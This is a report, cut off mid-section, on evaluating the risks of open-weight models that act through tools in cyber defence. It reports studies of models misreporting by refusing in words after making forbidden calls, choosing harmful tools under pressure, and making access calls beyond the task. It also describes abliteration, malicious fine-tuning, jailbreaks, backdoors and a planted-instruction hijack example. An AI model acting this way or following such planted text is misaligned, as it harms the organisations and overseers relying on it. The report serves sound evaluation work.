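# Evaluating the risk of tool use by open-weight AI models in defensive work

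## Open weights, tool calls and defensive work

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine the model's output for a given input. Many open-weight models can now use tools by writing a request for a web page, a database query or a shell command, which other software executes. People who defend computer networks want that ability because most of their work involves looking up information and then making changes, but attackers can download the same models. Evaluating the risk of tool use means working out what harm can follow when a model acts through tools, who or what would cause it, and how likely it is.

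*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model more exactly, as one that comes with its complete weights, its tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model processes), a full description of its architecture and enough code to run it on any input. A closed model is a service that takes in text through an interface, processes it with a hidden procedure that may include several models and filters, and returns text. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model (train it further on their own examples), but the weights stay on the company's machines.

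People often call open-weight models "open source", although the term strictly requires more than published weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, and that some, such as Meta with its Llama models, also attach a restrictive licence. The difference hardly matters for tool-use risk, because people can run or alter a model using its weights, without the training data. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of the two open-weight models it describes fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, and the smaller runs in 16 gigabytes of memory. Small security teams and small criminal groups can both afford this hardware.

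### What defenders do, and why it takes tools

Organisations receive many automated security warnings, and alert triage means deciding which of them deserve attention. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, describes incident response as the measures that contain and eliminate a confirmed intrusion. Forensics reconstructs what the intruder did from logs, disk contents and leftover malware. Other defenders look for vulnerabilities in software before anyone exploits them, then write and test the fixes.

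Researchers have studied some of these tasks more than others. Of the papers covered by another survey, *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), 22% deal with log or traffic analysis, 17% with automated incident response, 13% with incident investigation, 3% with forensics and 2% with alert triage. These are shares of papers, so they are weak evidence of what security teams actually use.

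A model without tools can help with some of this if a person supplies the data. One analyst in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study of security operations staff, described giving a language model the documentation for a Cisco wireless controller and then the controller's log file. That works for one device but not for an intrusion that has left traces on forty machines, where each finding determines which log to open next. *LLM agents security duality* cites an evaluation in which models without tool support and structured reasoning struggled with complex incident response and depended on human help.

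The need for tools is even clearer in finding vulnerabilities, because a model that cannot compile and run a program can only guess whether a suspected flaw is real. With tools, a model can find a large share of flaws. Bengio and colleagues report that an AI agent in one competition identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

Defenders have reasons to want these tools on an open-weight model. Logs contain sensitive data, and a local model can process them on the defender's own systems. Closed models also sometimes refuse defensive work that resembles an attack. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, had this problem when it investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents. It turned to open-weight models instead, CBS News reports in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

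### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. A tool call is text the model writes in a fixed format, which outside software recognises and executes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that gives it tools for a range of discretionary actions.

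A mid-sized company might run an open-weight model on its own servers as an incident-response agent. The agent has tools to search logs, run scripts in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), isolate a machine from the network and change firewall rules. One night, an alert shows that a laptop in the accounts department has logged in to a file server it had never used before.

1. The scaffold, the software around the model, assembles a text. It contains the company's instructions, a description of each tool with the arguments it accepts, and the alert.
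2. The model generates some reasoning and then a tool call, here a log search with the laptop's name and a range of hours. Nothing has happened on the network yet.
3. The scaffold checks that the call is well formed and that the company's rules permit it, runs the search under the company's credentials and appends the results to the text.
4. The model processes the longer text and continues. The logs show that the laptop's user opened an email attachment, so the next call runs the attachment in the sandbox, where it tries to contact an unfamiliar address.
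5. The model calls for the isolation of the laptop, then for a firewall rule that blocks the address. The loop ends when the model produces a final report instead of another call, or when it reaches a limit on steps.

OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models for this kind of loop, with a browser, a Python environment and any other functions a developer describes. It also trained them to rank conflicting instructions by origin, with the system message at the top and tool output at the bottom. The ranking matters because step 3 puts the company's instructions and whatever the logs contain into one text. But the ranking is a trained tendency that no software enforces.

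Tools differ a good deal in what a wrong call costs. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, the outcome of a workshop with about 140 experts, offers several ways to sort them, among them whether a tool only reads or also changes things, whether it touches untrusted material, and whether its effects are reversible. Applied to the example:

| Tool | What it can change | Undoing a wrong call |
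|---|---|---|
| Log search | Nothing, but outsiders wrote some of the text it returns | Nothing to undo |
| Script in a sandbox | Files inside the sandbox, as long as the sandbox holds | Discard the sandbox |
| Isolating a machine | One machine's connection, and every service that depends on it | Reconnect it; the interruption has already cost something |
| Changing firewall rules | Traffic for a whole network or a large part of it | Restore the rule; data may already have left |

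Log search exposes the model to text written by strangers, although it seems the safest of the four. For example, anyone who attempts a login chooses the username that the log records.

### Safeguards in the weights and around them

Model-level safeguards, such as refusing harmful requests, are trained into the weights. System-level safeguards operate outside them. For example, a company that hosts a model can screen inputs and outputs with classifiers, watch for suspicious accounts and ban them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds rate limits, safeguard updates and discontinuing the model, and notes that the developer loses all of these controls over downloaded copies.

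A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that a user who has downloaded the model can trivially disable them. They also use GPT-4o, a hosted model, to show why the ability to recall a model matters. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month when they wrote the paper.

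Model-level safeguards are distributed with the weights and work for anyone who runs the model as delivered. However, someone can tamper with the model by changing its weights to weaken the safeguards or increase harmful capabilities. One form of tampering, abliteration, suppresses refusal while leaving most capabilities intact. CBS News counted more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated". Developers may get more durable protection by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues find this promising for whole scientific domains such as hazardous biology, but leave open whether it would work for hacking, where offence and defence draw on much the same knowledge. A model that had never encountered an exploit would struggle to judge whether the attachment in the example contains one.

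Defenders can still use system-level safeguards, because whoever runs a copy of the model controls the system around it. OpenAI warns that companies using gpt-oss may have to rebuild protections that its hosted products include. The company in the example could require a person's approval before any machine goes offline, let the firewall tool add blocks but never open ports, and record every tool call. These measures protect the company from its own agent, but however well they work, they don't prevent misuse of a copy running on an attacker's server.

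### Four routes from tool access to harm

A person can directly ask the model to do harm. Suppose an intruder who already has a foothold in the company's network runs the same model with the same kinds of tool. The intruder can use the log search to check whether anyone has noticed the intrusion, isolate the security team's own machines, and change the firewall to open a way out for stolen data. A defender might make each of these calls for good reasons on another day, so it is hard for a refusal rule to separate malicious use from defensive use.

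The model may refuse if the conversation makes the theft obvious, but the intruder can then use a tampered copy that will make the call. Tests of the model as released will miss this. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's study of its own open-weight models, calls this omission a "key flaw" in earlier evaluations. Tampering can also hurt the defender. Open-weight models often pass through several parties before someone deploys them, and Casper and colleagues warn that any of those parties could insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. If the company had downloaded such a copy, its agent might dismiss every alert that mentions a certain address.

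Agent hijacking requires no access to the model. The attacker plants instructions in data that the agent will read. For example, the attacker might write in the email attachment that the payroll server is the source of the infection and that procedure requires isolating it immediately. The agent reads this in step 4 and takes the payroll server offline, using the company's tool and credentials.

The last route is the agent's own error, with no attacker acting on it. For example, it isolates the wrong machine on thin evidence, or treats "stop the intrusion" as permission to shut down remote access for the whole firm. NIST counts this among the security risks of agents because even an uncompromised model may threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system.

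NIST's request for information covers planted data, backdoors and misbehaviour by uncompromised models, but explicitly excludes the misuse of agents to carry out cyberattacks. That scope is reasonable for an agency, but it means that a good result for "agent security" may provide no information about what an attacker could do with the same model. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new kinds of threat, and that established security practice remains relevant but needs adapting.

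### Capability, propensity and exposure

Evaluators measure three things, and each route depends on a different mix of them. Capability is what a model can do. Propensity is how often it performs a harmful action when it has the chance. Exposure to attack is how easily an outsider can use the material an agent reads to steer it. Evaluators usually express this exposure as an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that make the model do what the attacker wanted.

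Separating the first two takes some care, because a model may avoid a harmful action only because it lacks the skill. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gives the model two simulated tools, one safe and one harmful, that would both complete its task, so skill doesn't explain which one it chooses. The model is told that the tools have the same outcome and is warned against the harmful one, but the safe one returns errors while pressure, such as a deadline, builds up. In one comparison, OpenAI's o4-mini chose harmful tools in 15.8% of cases when their names revealed the harm and in 59.3% when the names sounded harmless, although the descriptions and warnings were unchanged. One of the renamed tools gave access to logs by forcing a privilege escalation, a shortcut that the agent in the example could easily encounter.

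The risk from an ordinary misuser depends on both the model's capability to do the job and its propensity to comply. An attacker who tampers with the model changes the released model's propensity, which therefore matters much less, and capability matters most. The risk of hijacking depends on exposure and on what the company lets its tools do. An agent that makes mistakes may have no capability problem in the usual sense, as a simulation very close to the running example shows.

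*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models on 40 simulated intrusions each, in which they could query logs, fetch emails, isolate machines and block domains. Every model identified the real threat when it acted. DeepSeek 3.2, the only open-weight model, earned the highest overall score, 3.45, but took at least one wrong containment action in 65% of incidents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned the lowest score, 2.37, but had the lowest rate of wrong containment, 45%. The ranking results from the scoring, which caps the penalty for wrong actions and does not penalize missed containment. Barnes cautions against using the total score to decide on deployment. Planted instructions, which were counted separately, succeeded in 15% of cases against DeepSeek and 20% against Sonnet when they were written to fit the context. More complex ones succeeded in 10% of cases against DeepSeek and 0% against Sonnet.

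This single-author study covers late-2025 models and only a few incidents, and the small gaps between the hijacking rates could well be noise. The mismatch between total score and restraint is a more reliable finding, because it follows from how the total is calculated.

A harmful-action rate can be low because the model refuses or because its responses never reach a resolution, and *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) separates these two causes. Judged by the rate alone, an agent that runs out of steps before it can open the firewall would look as safe as one that declined to open it. A better scaffold might therefore raise the measured rate even if the weights stay the same.

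## Will the model call a harmful tool?

Evaluators usually measure a model's propensity for harmful tool use by giving it scenarios with tools that could do damage and calculating the share in which it calls at least one of those tools. This is easy to automate because a program can check the tool calls without interpreting any text.

The measure is crude, though, because it counts one call the same as twenty and a network scan the same as a wiped disk. The result also depends on how long the evaluators let the agent run. If a model has a 10% chance of calling a harmful tool at each step, 41% of five-step runs and 65% of ten-step runs will include at least one such call.

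### Five models and their tampered copies

Barbero Castejon and Vecina Tebar (2025), in *Actions speak louder than words*, used this measure to test whether tampering makes open-weight models more likely to call harmful tools. They did the work in November 2025 at a hackathon run by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, and it is not peer-reviewed. They tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Ministral-8B, MiroThinker-8B and gpt-oss-120b, each alongside a tampered copy that someone else had already published on Hugging Face. Four of the five copies have "abliterated" in their names.

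The study lists 125 scenarios. The 43 in cybersecurity involve reconnaissance, exploitation and attacks on cloud services. The 35 in biology involve protein editing, chemical synthesis and obtaining controlled agents. The other 47, which the study labels "decision-making", are extreme dilemmas about killing, suicide and violence. In each of the 125, the model receives a malicious instruction and a set of tools, then works in a standard agent loop called ReAct, with a limit on steps. The tools simulate functions such as password scanning and data retrieval. A scenario counts towards the rate if the model calls at least one "non-neutral" tool, meaning one that could pose a security risk.

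The ten versions called a non-neutral tool at rates from 18.7% to 99.3%, with a median of 93.8%. Most did so nearly every time, with or without tampering. The original gpt-oss-120b (18.7%) and the original MiroThinker-8B (24%) did so much less often.

| Model | Cybersecurity, original → tampered | Biology, original → tampered |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 55% → 87% | 0% → 68% |
| MiroThinker-8B | Slight fall | 12% → 44% |
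| Ministral-8B | Both between 92% and 99% | Both between 84% and 88% |
| Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B | All between 92% and 99% | All between about 92% and 100% |

The largest change was in decision-making, where gpt-oss-120b went from 1% to 94%.

The overall figure of 18.7% for the original gpt-oss-120b averages 55% in cybersecurity with 1% and 0% in the other two domains. It doesn't reflect the model's behaviour in any of the three, and the 55% is more relevant to someone choosing a model for network defence. Even before anyone tampered with it, the model refused far less reliably when the subject was hacking than when it was violence or biology. Barbero Castejon and Vecina Tebar suggest that risky actions in cybersecurity may look like routine problem-solving, which seems plausible because attackers' and defenders' work overlaps so much.

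They also suggest that larger models were more stable under tampering. The evidence for this is weak, because the largest model in the study changed the most, and five models from four developers are too few to separate the effects of size and training.

### McNemar's test

Both versions of each model faced the same scenarios, so the study compares them with McNemar's test, which is meant for paired yes-or-no results. The test ignores every scenario in which the two versions did the same thing. It uses only *b*, the number of scenarios in which the tampered version alone made a call, and *c*, the number in which the original alone did. If tampering had no effect, a difference would be as likely to go one way as the other, so *b* and *c* should be roughly equal, like heads and tails. A common form of the test calculates

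(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

and then looks up how often chance alone would produce a value at least that large, using a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

MiroThinker-8B's published biology figures are 12% before tampering, 44% after and p = 0.0133. These fit a set of 25 scenarios in which both versions made a call in 3, only the tampered version did in 8, only the original did in none, and neither did in 14. The formula gives (8 − 1)² / 8 = 6.125, and chance would produce a value that large about 1.3% of the time. For gpt-oss-120b in decision-making, the study reports a change of +44 and a p-value below one in ten billion. That fits 44 scenarios changing in one direction and none in the other, which chance is very unlikely to explain.

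The MiroThinker result is less certain. Comparing five models in three domains takes fifteen tests, and the usual Bonferroni correction for that many would require a p-value below 0.0033.

The test is also poor at detecting increases in models that already make calls nearly every time. For a p-value below 0.05, at least six scenarios have to change in one direction if none change in the other. If a Qwen model already makes calls in 23 of 25 scenarios, tampering can add calls in only two more. The study found no significant change in the Qwen and Ministral models, but this isn't evidence that they resist tampering. Barbero Castejon and Vecina Tebar attribute the result to low baseline safety.

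The study lists 35 biology scenarios, but the example uses 25 because no whole number out of 35 comes to 44%. Similarly, one call in 47 decision-making scenarios would be 2%, not 1%. Missing or repeated runs may explain these mismatches, which don't cast doubt on the large effects but do make the exact percentages less reliable.

### From tool calls to "autonomous risk"

Barbero Castejon and Vecina Tebar conclude that autonomous harmful tool use is a significant source of risk. The models chose their own tools and steps, but the user gave them a malicious goal in every scenario. The study therefore measures how readily a model helps someone who asks it to do harm, and provides little information about whether an agent with a legitimate task would take harmful actions on its own. Some prompts were more openly harmful than others, but the study didn't label which, so it can't show whether the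 models held back more when the harm was obvious.

The lack of harmless tasks is a bigger problem. A rate of 99% could mean that a model readily helps attackers, or just that it calls whatever tools it has. A low rate is ambiguous too. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models both harmful and harmless requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Command R 7B made a tool call in response to only 11% of the harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools for only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B, so its low rate on harmful requests at least partly reflected a general tendency to use tools less often.

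A call to a simulated tool isn't itself harm. A simulated password scanner returns whatever its programmer decided, so the study can't show that any of these attacks would have worked. Running a password scanner can also be legitimate, since a defender might run one on a real network every week.

The change in gpt-oss-120b is still informative because the scenarios and tools stayed the same while the weights changed. The most likely explanation is that the original model had been refusing to make the calls and the tampered copy no longer refused. Including harmless tasks could also have ruled out the possibility that tampering made the model more willing to call tools of any kind.

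### GLM-5.2: malicious questions and exploit tasks

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, tested GLM-5.2, a later and more capable open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes two tests of whether the model refuses cyber requests. Their outcomes were very different, which shows how much the result can depend on the test.

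In one test, CAISI sent GLM-5.2 a set of 30 single requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and malicious payloads, sabotage and evading defences. Each request stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because many cyber requests could otherwise be legitimate. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. That jailbreak tended to make the answers less detailed.

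In the other, the model worked as an agent on 10 tasks from ExploitBench. Each task supplies a vulnerable build of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the patch that fixes the flaw, and the agent has to build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI counted how many messages the model completed before it refused to continue, up to 300, and GLM-5.2 never refused.

CAISI ran the model on its own servers with the trained-in refusals intact and no added filters, as a company hosting it might. From the two results it infers that the safeguards don't fully prevent help with offensive tasks when the request isn't overtly malicious. That is one possible explanation. But the exploit tasks differ from the questions in two ways, since they omit any malicious purpose and also require the model to act through tools instead of answering. CAISI's cyber tests fill only two of the four possible combinations:

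| | Model answers in text | Model acts through tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious purpose stated** | Mostly refused | Not tested |
| **No malicious purpose stated** | Not tested | Never refused |

### Acting or framing?

Other researchers have tested the missing combination in the top row, although with different models. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, took openly malicious requests and presented each one to eight open-weight models in several ways, moving gradually from conversation to action. They began with an ordinary conversation. Then they added a system prompt that encouraged tool use, without providing any tools. Next they made the relevant tools visible but told the model to answer in prose, and finally they told it to carry out the request. These are the refusal rates for five of the models:

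| Model | Conversation | Agent prompt, no tools | Tools visible, prose requested | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 39.5% | 9.6% |

All eight models refused less when told to act, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. The agent prompt alone made little difference. Much of the drop appeared once the models could see the tools, even though they were told to reply in prose. The agent prompt in that condition also told them to make tool calls, which confounds the comparison, but refusal still fell in every model when Rodríguez and colleagues removed that instruction.

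The comparison is imperfect because the exact wording varied between conditions and the researchers measured refusal differently, using another model to assess conversations and a program to check for the relevant tool calls. They also switched off the models' extended reasoning where they could, though many real agents would leave it on. Still, models seem to refuse less when acting through tools, even when the request remains openly malicious.

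The gap between conversation and action probably isn't enough to explain GLM-5.2's behaviour. If GLM-5.2 refused malicious tasks as often as Qwen3-32B did when told to act, 29.5% of the time, the chance of it refusing none of ten independent tasks would be about 3%. At gpt-oss-20b's rate, the chance would be less than one in a million. Only a model as compliant as Llama-3.1-8B would have a fair chance, about 36%, of refusing none. The ten exploit tasks aren't really independent, because they all concern the same browser engine, and GLM-5.2 may have an unusually large gap between conversation and action. But CAISI's explanation that framing matters seems to account for at least part of the difference.

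*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) provides more direct evidence that models respond to how a request is framed. It tested seven small open-weight models with a tool that fetches a web page. The models called the tool 95–100% of the time when asked for a harmless summary of the page, and 8–90% of the time when asked to use the same page for something harmful. The researchers then divided 147 of the harmful requests into a topic (such as a controlled substance), an operation (explain how to produce it) and a level of detail (step by step), and replaced or removed each part in turn. Neutralising the operation changed the rate of tool calls by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the level of detail. The effect of the operation ranged from −6 to 40 points across models.

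This result doesn't apply directly to ExploitBench, because an exploit task still asks for a dangerous operation and lacks only the malicious purpose. An experiment by Sehwag and colleagues is perhaps a closer parallel. They found that o4-mini was much more likely to choose the harmful tool when the tools had harmless-sounding names, and concluded that models rely more on explicit signs of harm than on reasoning about consequences. CAISI could settle the question for GLM-5.2 by stating a criminal purpose in each exploit task, and by giving the model the 30 malicious requests as tasks with working tools.

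If the framing of a request mostly determines whether a model refuses, refusal mainly stops people who say what they are doing. An intruder can ask for an exploit without mentioning the victim. A defender checking whether a flaw is serious would ask the same way, so a model that refused the ten tasks would also have refused some legitimate users.

### Why refusal weakens when tools are present

Rodríguez and colleagues tested whether models given tools still pick up on the harm in a request. They looked at the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Using ordinary conversations, they found a direction in these activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The same direction still separated the two fairly well when the models had tools, scoring between 0.76 and 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So the information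 about harm is still there, but it takes a stronger signal to trigger a refusal. The gaps were largest for requests that the models processed as only mildly harmful.

Refusals were also easier to break when the models had tools. The researchers took requests that a model had refused both in conversation and with tools, then ran an automated attack that searches for characters to add to the prompt. Within 40 steps, the attack broke 92% of Qwen3-32B's refusals with tools and 8% of its refusals in conversation. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 100% and 0%.

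Gupta and colleagues tried to fix the problem by intervening in the models' activations. They found a direction associated with refusal, and a weaker signal along it predicted unsafe tool calls in all five of their models. Restoring the signal to its level in conversation prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly because the model stopped calling tools. When they strengthened the signal enough to eliminate nearly all unsafe calls, the models also stopped using tools for harmless requests or produced degraded text. The signal might therefore be more useful for monitoring an agent than for controlling it.

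### When a refusal in words doesn't stop the call

A defender can't rely on a chat test to predict what a model will do when it has tools. Gupta and colleagues took only the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat and counted how many led to an unsafe call when the model had tools. The share was 52% for Qwen3-14B, 29% for Mistral-7B, 23% for Llama-3.1-70B, 13% for Gemma 3 27B and 10% for Command R 7B. Wording may account for some of these unsafe calls, because the versions of the requests with tools mention specific tools and the chat versions don't.

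A model can make a forbidden tool call and refuse the request in the same interaction. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models, including the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7, mostly with jailbreak requests for protected data. All six sometimes refused the request in their final reply after they had already made a forbidden call. This still happened 219 times when the system prompt told the model to check whether each action was authorised. Someone who reads only the final reply would mistake these cases for successful refusals.

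They also tested whether naming the tool in the request caused the gap between the models' words and actions. One version of the prompt named the tool, and the other only described the goal. Five of the six models, including all three open-weight ones, showed no significant difference between the two versions. This makes it less likely that the gap is simply a result of suggesting a tool to the model.

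Deployers can change a model's behaviour somewhat through the system prompt. Adding a safety reminder raised the share of interactions with no forbidden call from 23% to 60% for GLM-4.7 and from 21% to 38% for DeepSeek V3.2. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, a similar reminder cut the rate of unsafe calls after a chat refusal from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral-7B. When Nawal and colleagues combined a safety warning with a more restrictive description of the tool, models still made the call for 6–72% of harmful requests. A reminder is easy to add, so a defender might as well include one, but the benefit depends too much on the model for it to be the main protection.

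Cartagena and Teixeira ran the same scenarios with software rules that blocked forbidden calls before they executed and removed personal data from the tools' output. The rules limited what the calls could do, but the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before. The models revealed personal data less often, with a drop of 31 percentage points for GLM-4.7.

### What different benchmarks count

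Several benchmarks are meant to measure the safety of tool use, but they count different things. *SafeToolBench* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,200 risky instructions in 16 everyday domains such as banking and healthcare, each paired with a ready-made plan of tool calls. The model has to flag the risk before anything runs, and its score is the share of instructions it flags. When the prompt didn't ask about risk, every model scored 0%. With a simple question about risk, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 26% of the instructions that involved several applications and 28% of those that involved one. A scoring procedure that rates the instruction, the tool and the combination of the two raised its score to about 45%, and GPT-4o reached about 82% with the same procedure.

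Barbero Castejon and Vecina Tebar cite *SafeToolBench* and also describe their own set-up as prospective, but the two studies measure different abilities. A model that recognises a dangerous plan when asked about it could still carry it out when nobody asks. The main score also includes only risky instructions, so a model that flagged everything would score 100% despite being useless for triage.

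*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) measures whether the model completes a harmful task. The benchmark has 110 explicitly malicious tasks across 11 categories of harm, including cybercrime and fraud, expanded to 440 by varying the detail and adding hints. In one task, the agent has to find someone who sells fake passports and order one. A program checks whether the agent called the right tools in the right order and wrote to the right address, while another model judges only whether the email asks for the passport. The agent gets partial credit if it meets some of these conditions. The benchmark measures refusal separately.

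This is more informative than counting a single call, because an agent that starts badly and gives up gets a lower score than one that finishes. Each harmful task also has a harmless counterpart, such as reporting a lost passport to a consulate, so evaluators can tell whether a model fails because it refuses or because it can't do the work. However, the tools are synthetic, and Andriushchenko and colleagues describe the tasks as proxies for harm that are easier than real ones. Rodríguez and colleagues drew their malicious requests from this benchmark, so their results have the same limitation.

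ToolEmu, an older benchmark, covers accidents rather than misuse. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), it uses GPT-4 to imitate the tools, which takes about 15 minutes compared with 8 hours for a real sandbox. But human reviewers judged only 68.8% of the failures it identified to be real risks.

| Study | The model's task | What evaluators count | Harmless comparison |
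|---|---|---|---|
| Barbero Castejon and Vecina Tebar | Pursue a malicious goal with simulated tools | At least one call to a non-neutral tool | None |
| Xia and colleagues | Assess a risky instruction and its planned calls | Whether it flags the risk | None in the main score |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | Complete a malicious task in several steps | How much it completes, and whether it refuses | A harmless version of each task |
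| Sehwag and colleagues | Finish a task while under pressure | Whether it chooses the harmful tool | A safe tool for the same task |
| Cartagena and Teixeira | Respond to requests for protected data | Forbidden calls and refusals in text | Requests for permitted data |
| Gupta and colleagues | Respond to the same request with and without tools | Forbidden calls after a refusal in chat | Harmless requests in the same format |
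| Nawal and colleagues | Use a web page for a harmful purpose | The call, and harmful answers with or without it | A summary of the same page |

Comparisons using harmless requests matter most for models that use tools freely. In the study by Cartagena and Teixeira, DeepSeek V3.2 triggered the rules against forbidden calls in 14.2% of interactions where the request was legitimate, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. In one case with no malicious instruction, the user asked only for a server's logging level. DeepSeek looked it up correctly, then made a second call that returned the entire configuration, including its secrets. For a company running the model as an incident-response agent, unnecessary calls like this could matter more than how the model responds to an openly criminal request.

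Comparing models only on interactions where they use tools can also change the ranking. Without a safety reminder, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of interactions, and the other five models did so in 21–33%. This gap came mostly from how often the models used tools. Claude made no tool calls in 74% of interactions, and among interactions with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time. The benchmark treats almost any access to its sensitive data as forbidden, so these figures exaggerate how harmful the calls would be in practice.

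A model can still cause harm without calling the tool. In the study by Nawal and colleagues, Mistral-7B called the retrieval tool for only 7.8% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven models, but it often answered from memory instead. Counting those answers raised its rate of harmful responses to 67.2%, higher than that of four models that called the tool far more often.

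## What the model can do once its safeguards are removed

In the Apart Research comparison, a tampered copy of gpt-oss-120b often made risky tool calls in biology that the original never made. An attacker can run either version, so testing only the released one understates the risk of open weights, even if that version resists jailbreaks. CAISI warned alongside its jailbreak tests of GLM-5.2 that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well these hold up against prompts.

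A worst-case evaluation estimates the most a determined attacker could get the model to do with access to its weights. The evaluators alter the model as such an attacker would, give it suitable tools and measure what it can do. They may still miss something that a real attacker would find, and the result does not measure how many people would make the effort.

Many people have removed a model's refusals, which takes few resources. Training a model to be more capable requires data, expertise and a lot of computing time, and may not work.

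### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried both on gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. OpenAI calls the method malicious fine-tuning. The imagined attacker has technical expertise, can collect data on the dangerous task and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but couldn't build a model of this quality from scratch. To simulate this attacker, OpenAI used its most effective internal reinforcement learning methods, which train a model by rewarding successful outputs.

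Training the model not to refuse requests brought its refusal rate close to 0% without harming its general abilities. The researchers then trained separately for capability in biology and in cybersecurity.

For biology, the researchers trained the model to use a web browser while it worked on specialist questions. The effect was clearest on a benchmark of long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored 0% because it refused to answer, while the altered model scored above the expert baseline of roughly 20%. The altered model remained below experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that.

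For cybersecurity, the researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a program or system to find a hidden string. They trained the model on 264 of these, mostly at high-school and college level, and gave it a terminal, standard penetration-testing software and a browser that blocked sites containing solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. They also used five cyber ranges, emulated networks where an attack needs a series of dependent steps.

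| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals by the released model | Frequent on one of the four main benchmarks | None |
| Effect of malicious fine-tuning | Large gains on many benchmarks | A slight gain on professional challenges, within the margin of error |
| Compared with OpenAI's o3 | One point higher on one main benchmark, lower on the others | Lower on the challenges |
| Hardest test | Below experts at finding protocol errors | 0% on the ranges without hints, as for o3 |

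Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing the model's refusals and giving it a browser. Neither change could help much in cybersecurity, where the original model had never refused the tasks. Even after training, the model didn't try the browser in 74% of cases, and browsing found something useful in only 4%.

When the model failed a cyber task, it was usually because it misjudged how long commands could run, made malformed tool calls or gave up on promising approaches too early, not because it lacked hacking skill. An attacker would have trouble fixing these weaknesses by training the model on a few hundred puzzles, but developers work on them when they train the next general-purpose agent.

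OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3 because it had judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its own risk framework at which a model would, for example, give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The altered model mostly scored below o3, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. OpenAI was judging its own product against its own threshold, but tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, gave broadly similar results. In those tests, the altered model scored on average about the same as o3 and 3–5 points above the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

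The researchers didn't fine-tune the competing open-weight models in the same way, which makes gpt-oss look stronger relative to them than it was. That is cautious for a developer asking whether its release adds anything new, but it leaves the worst case for DeepSeek and the others unknown. The cyber result could be too low, because the scaffold was simple and the training data contained no real, previously unknown vulnerabilities.

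### Success after many attempts

An attacker doesn't have to succeed the first time. Evaluators allow for this with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over all the tasks in a test. If a model solves a particular task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, then for that task

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

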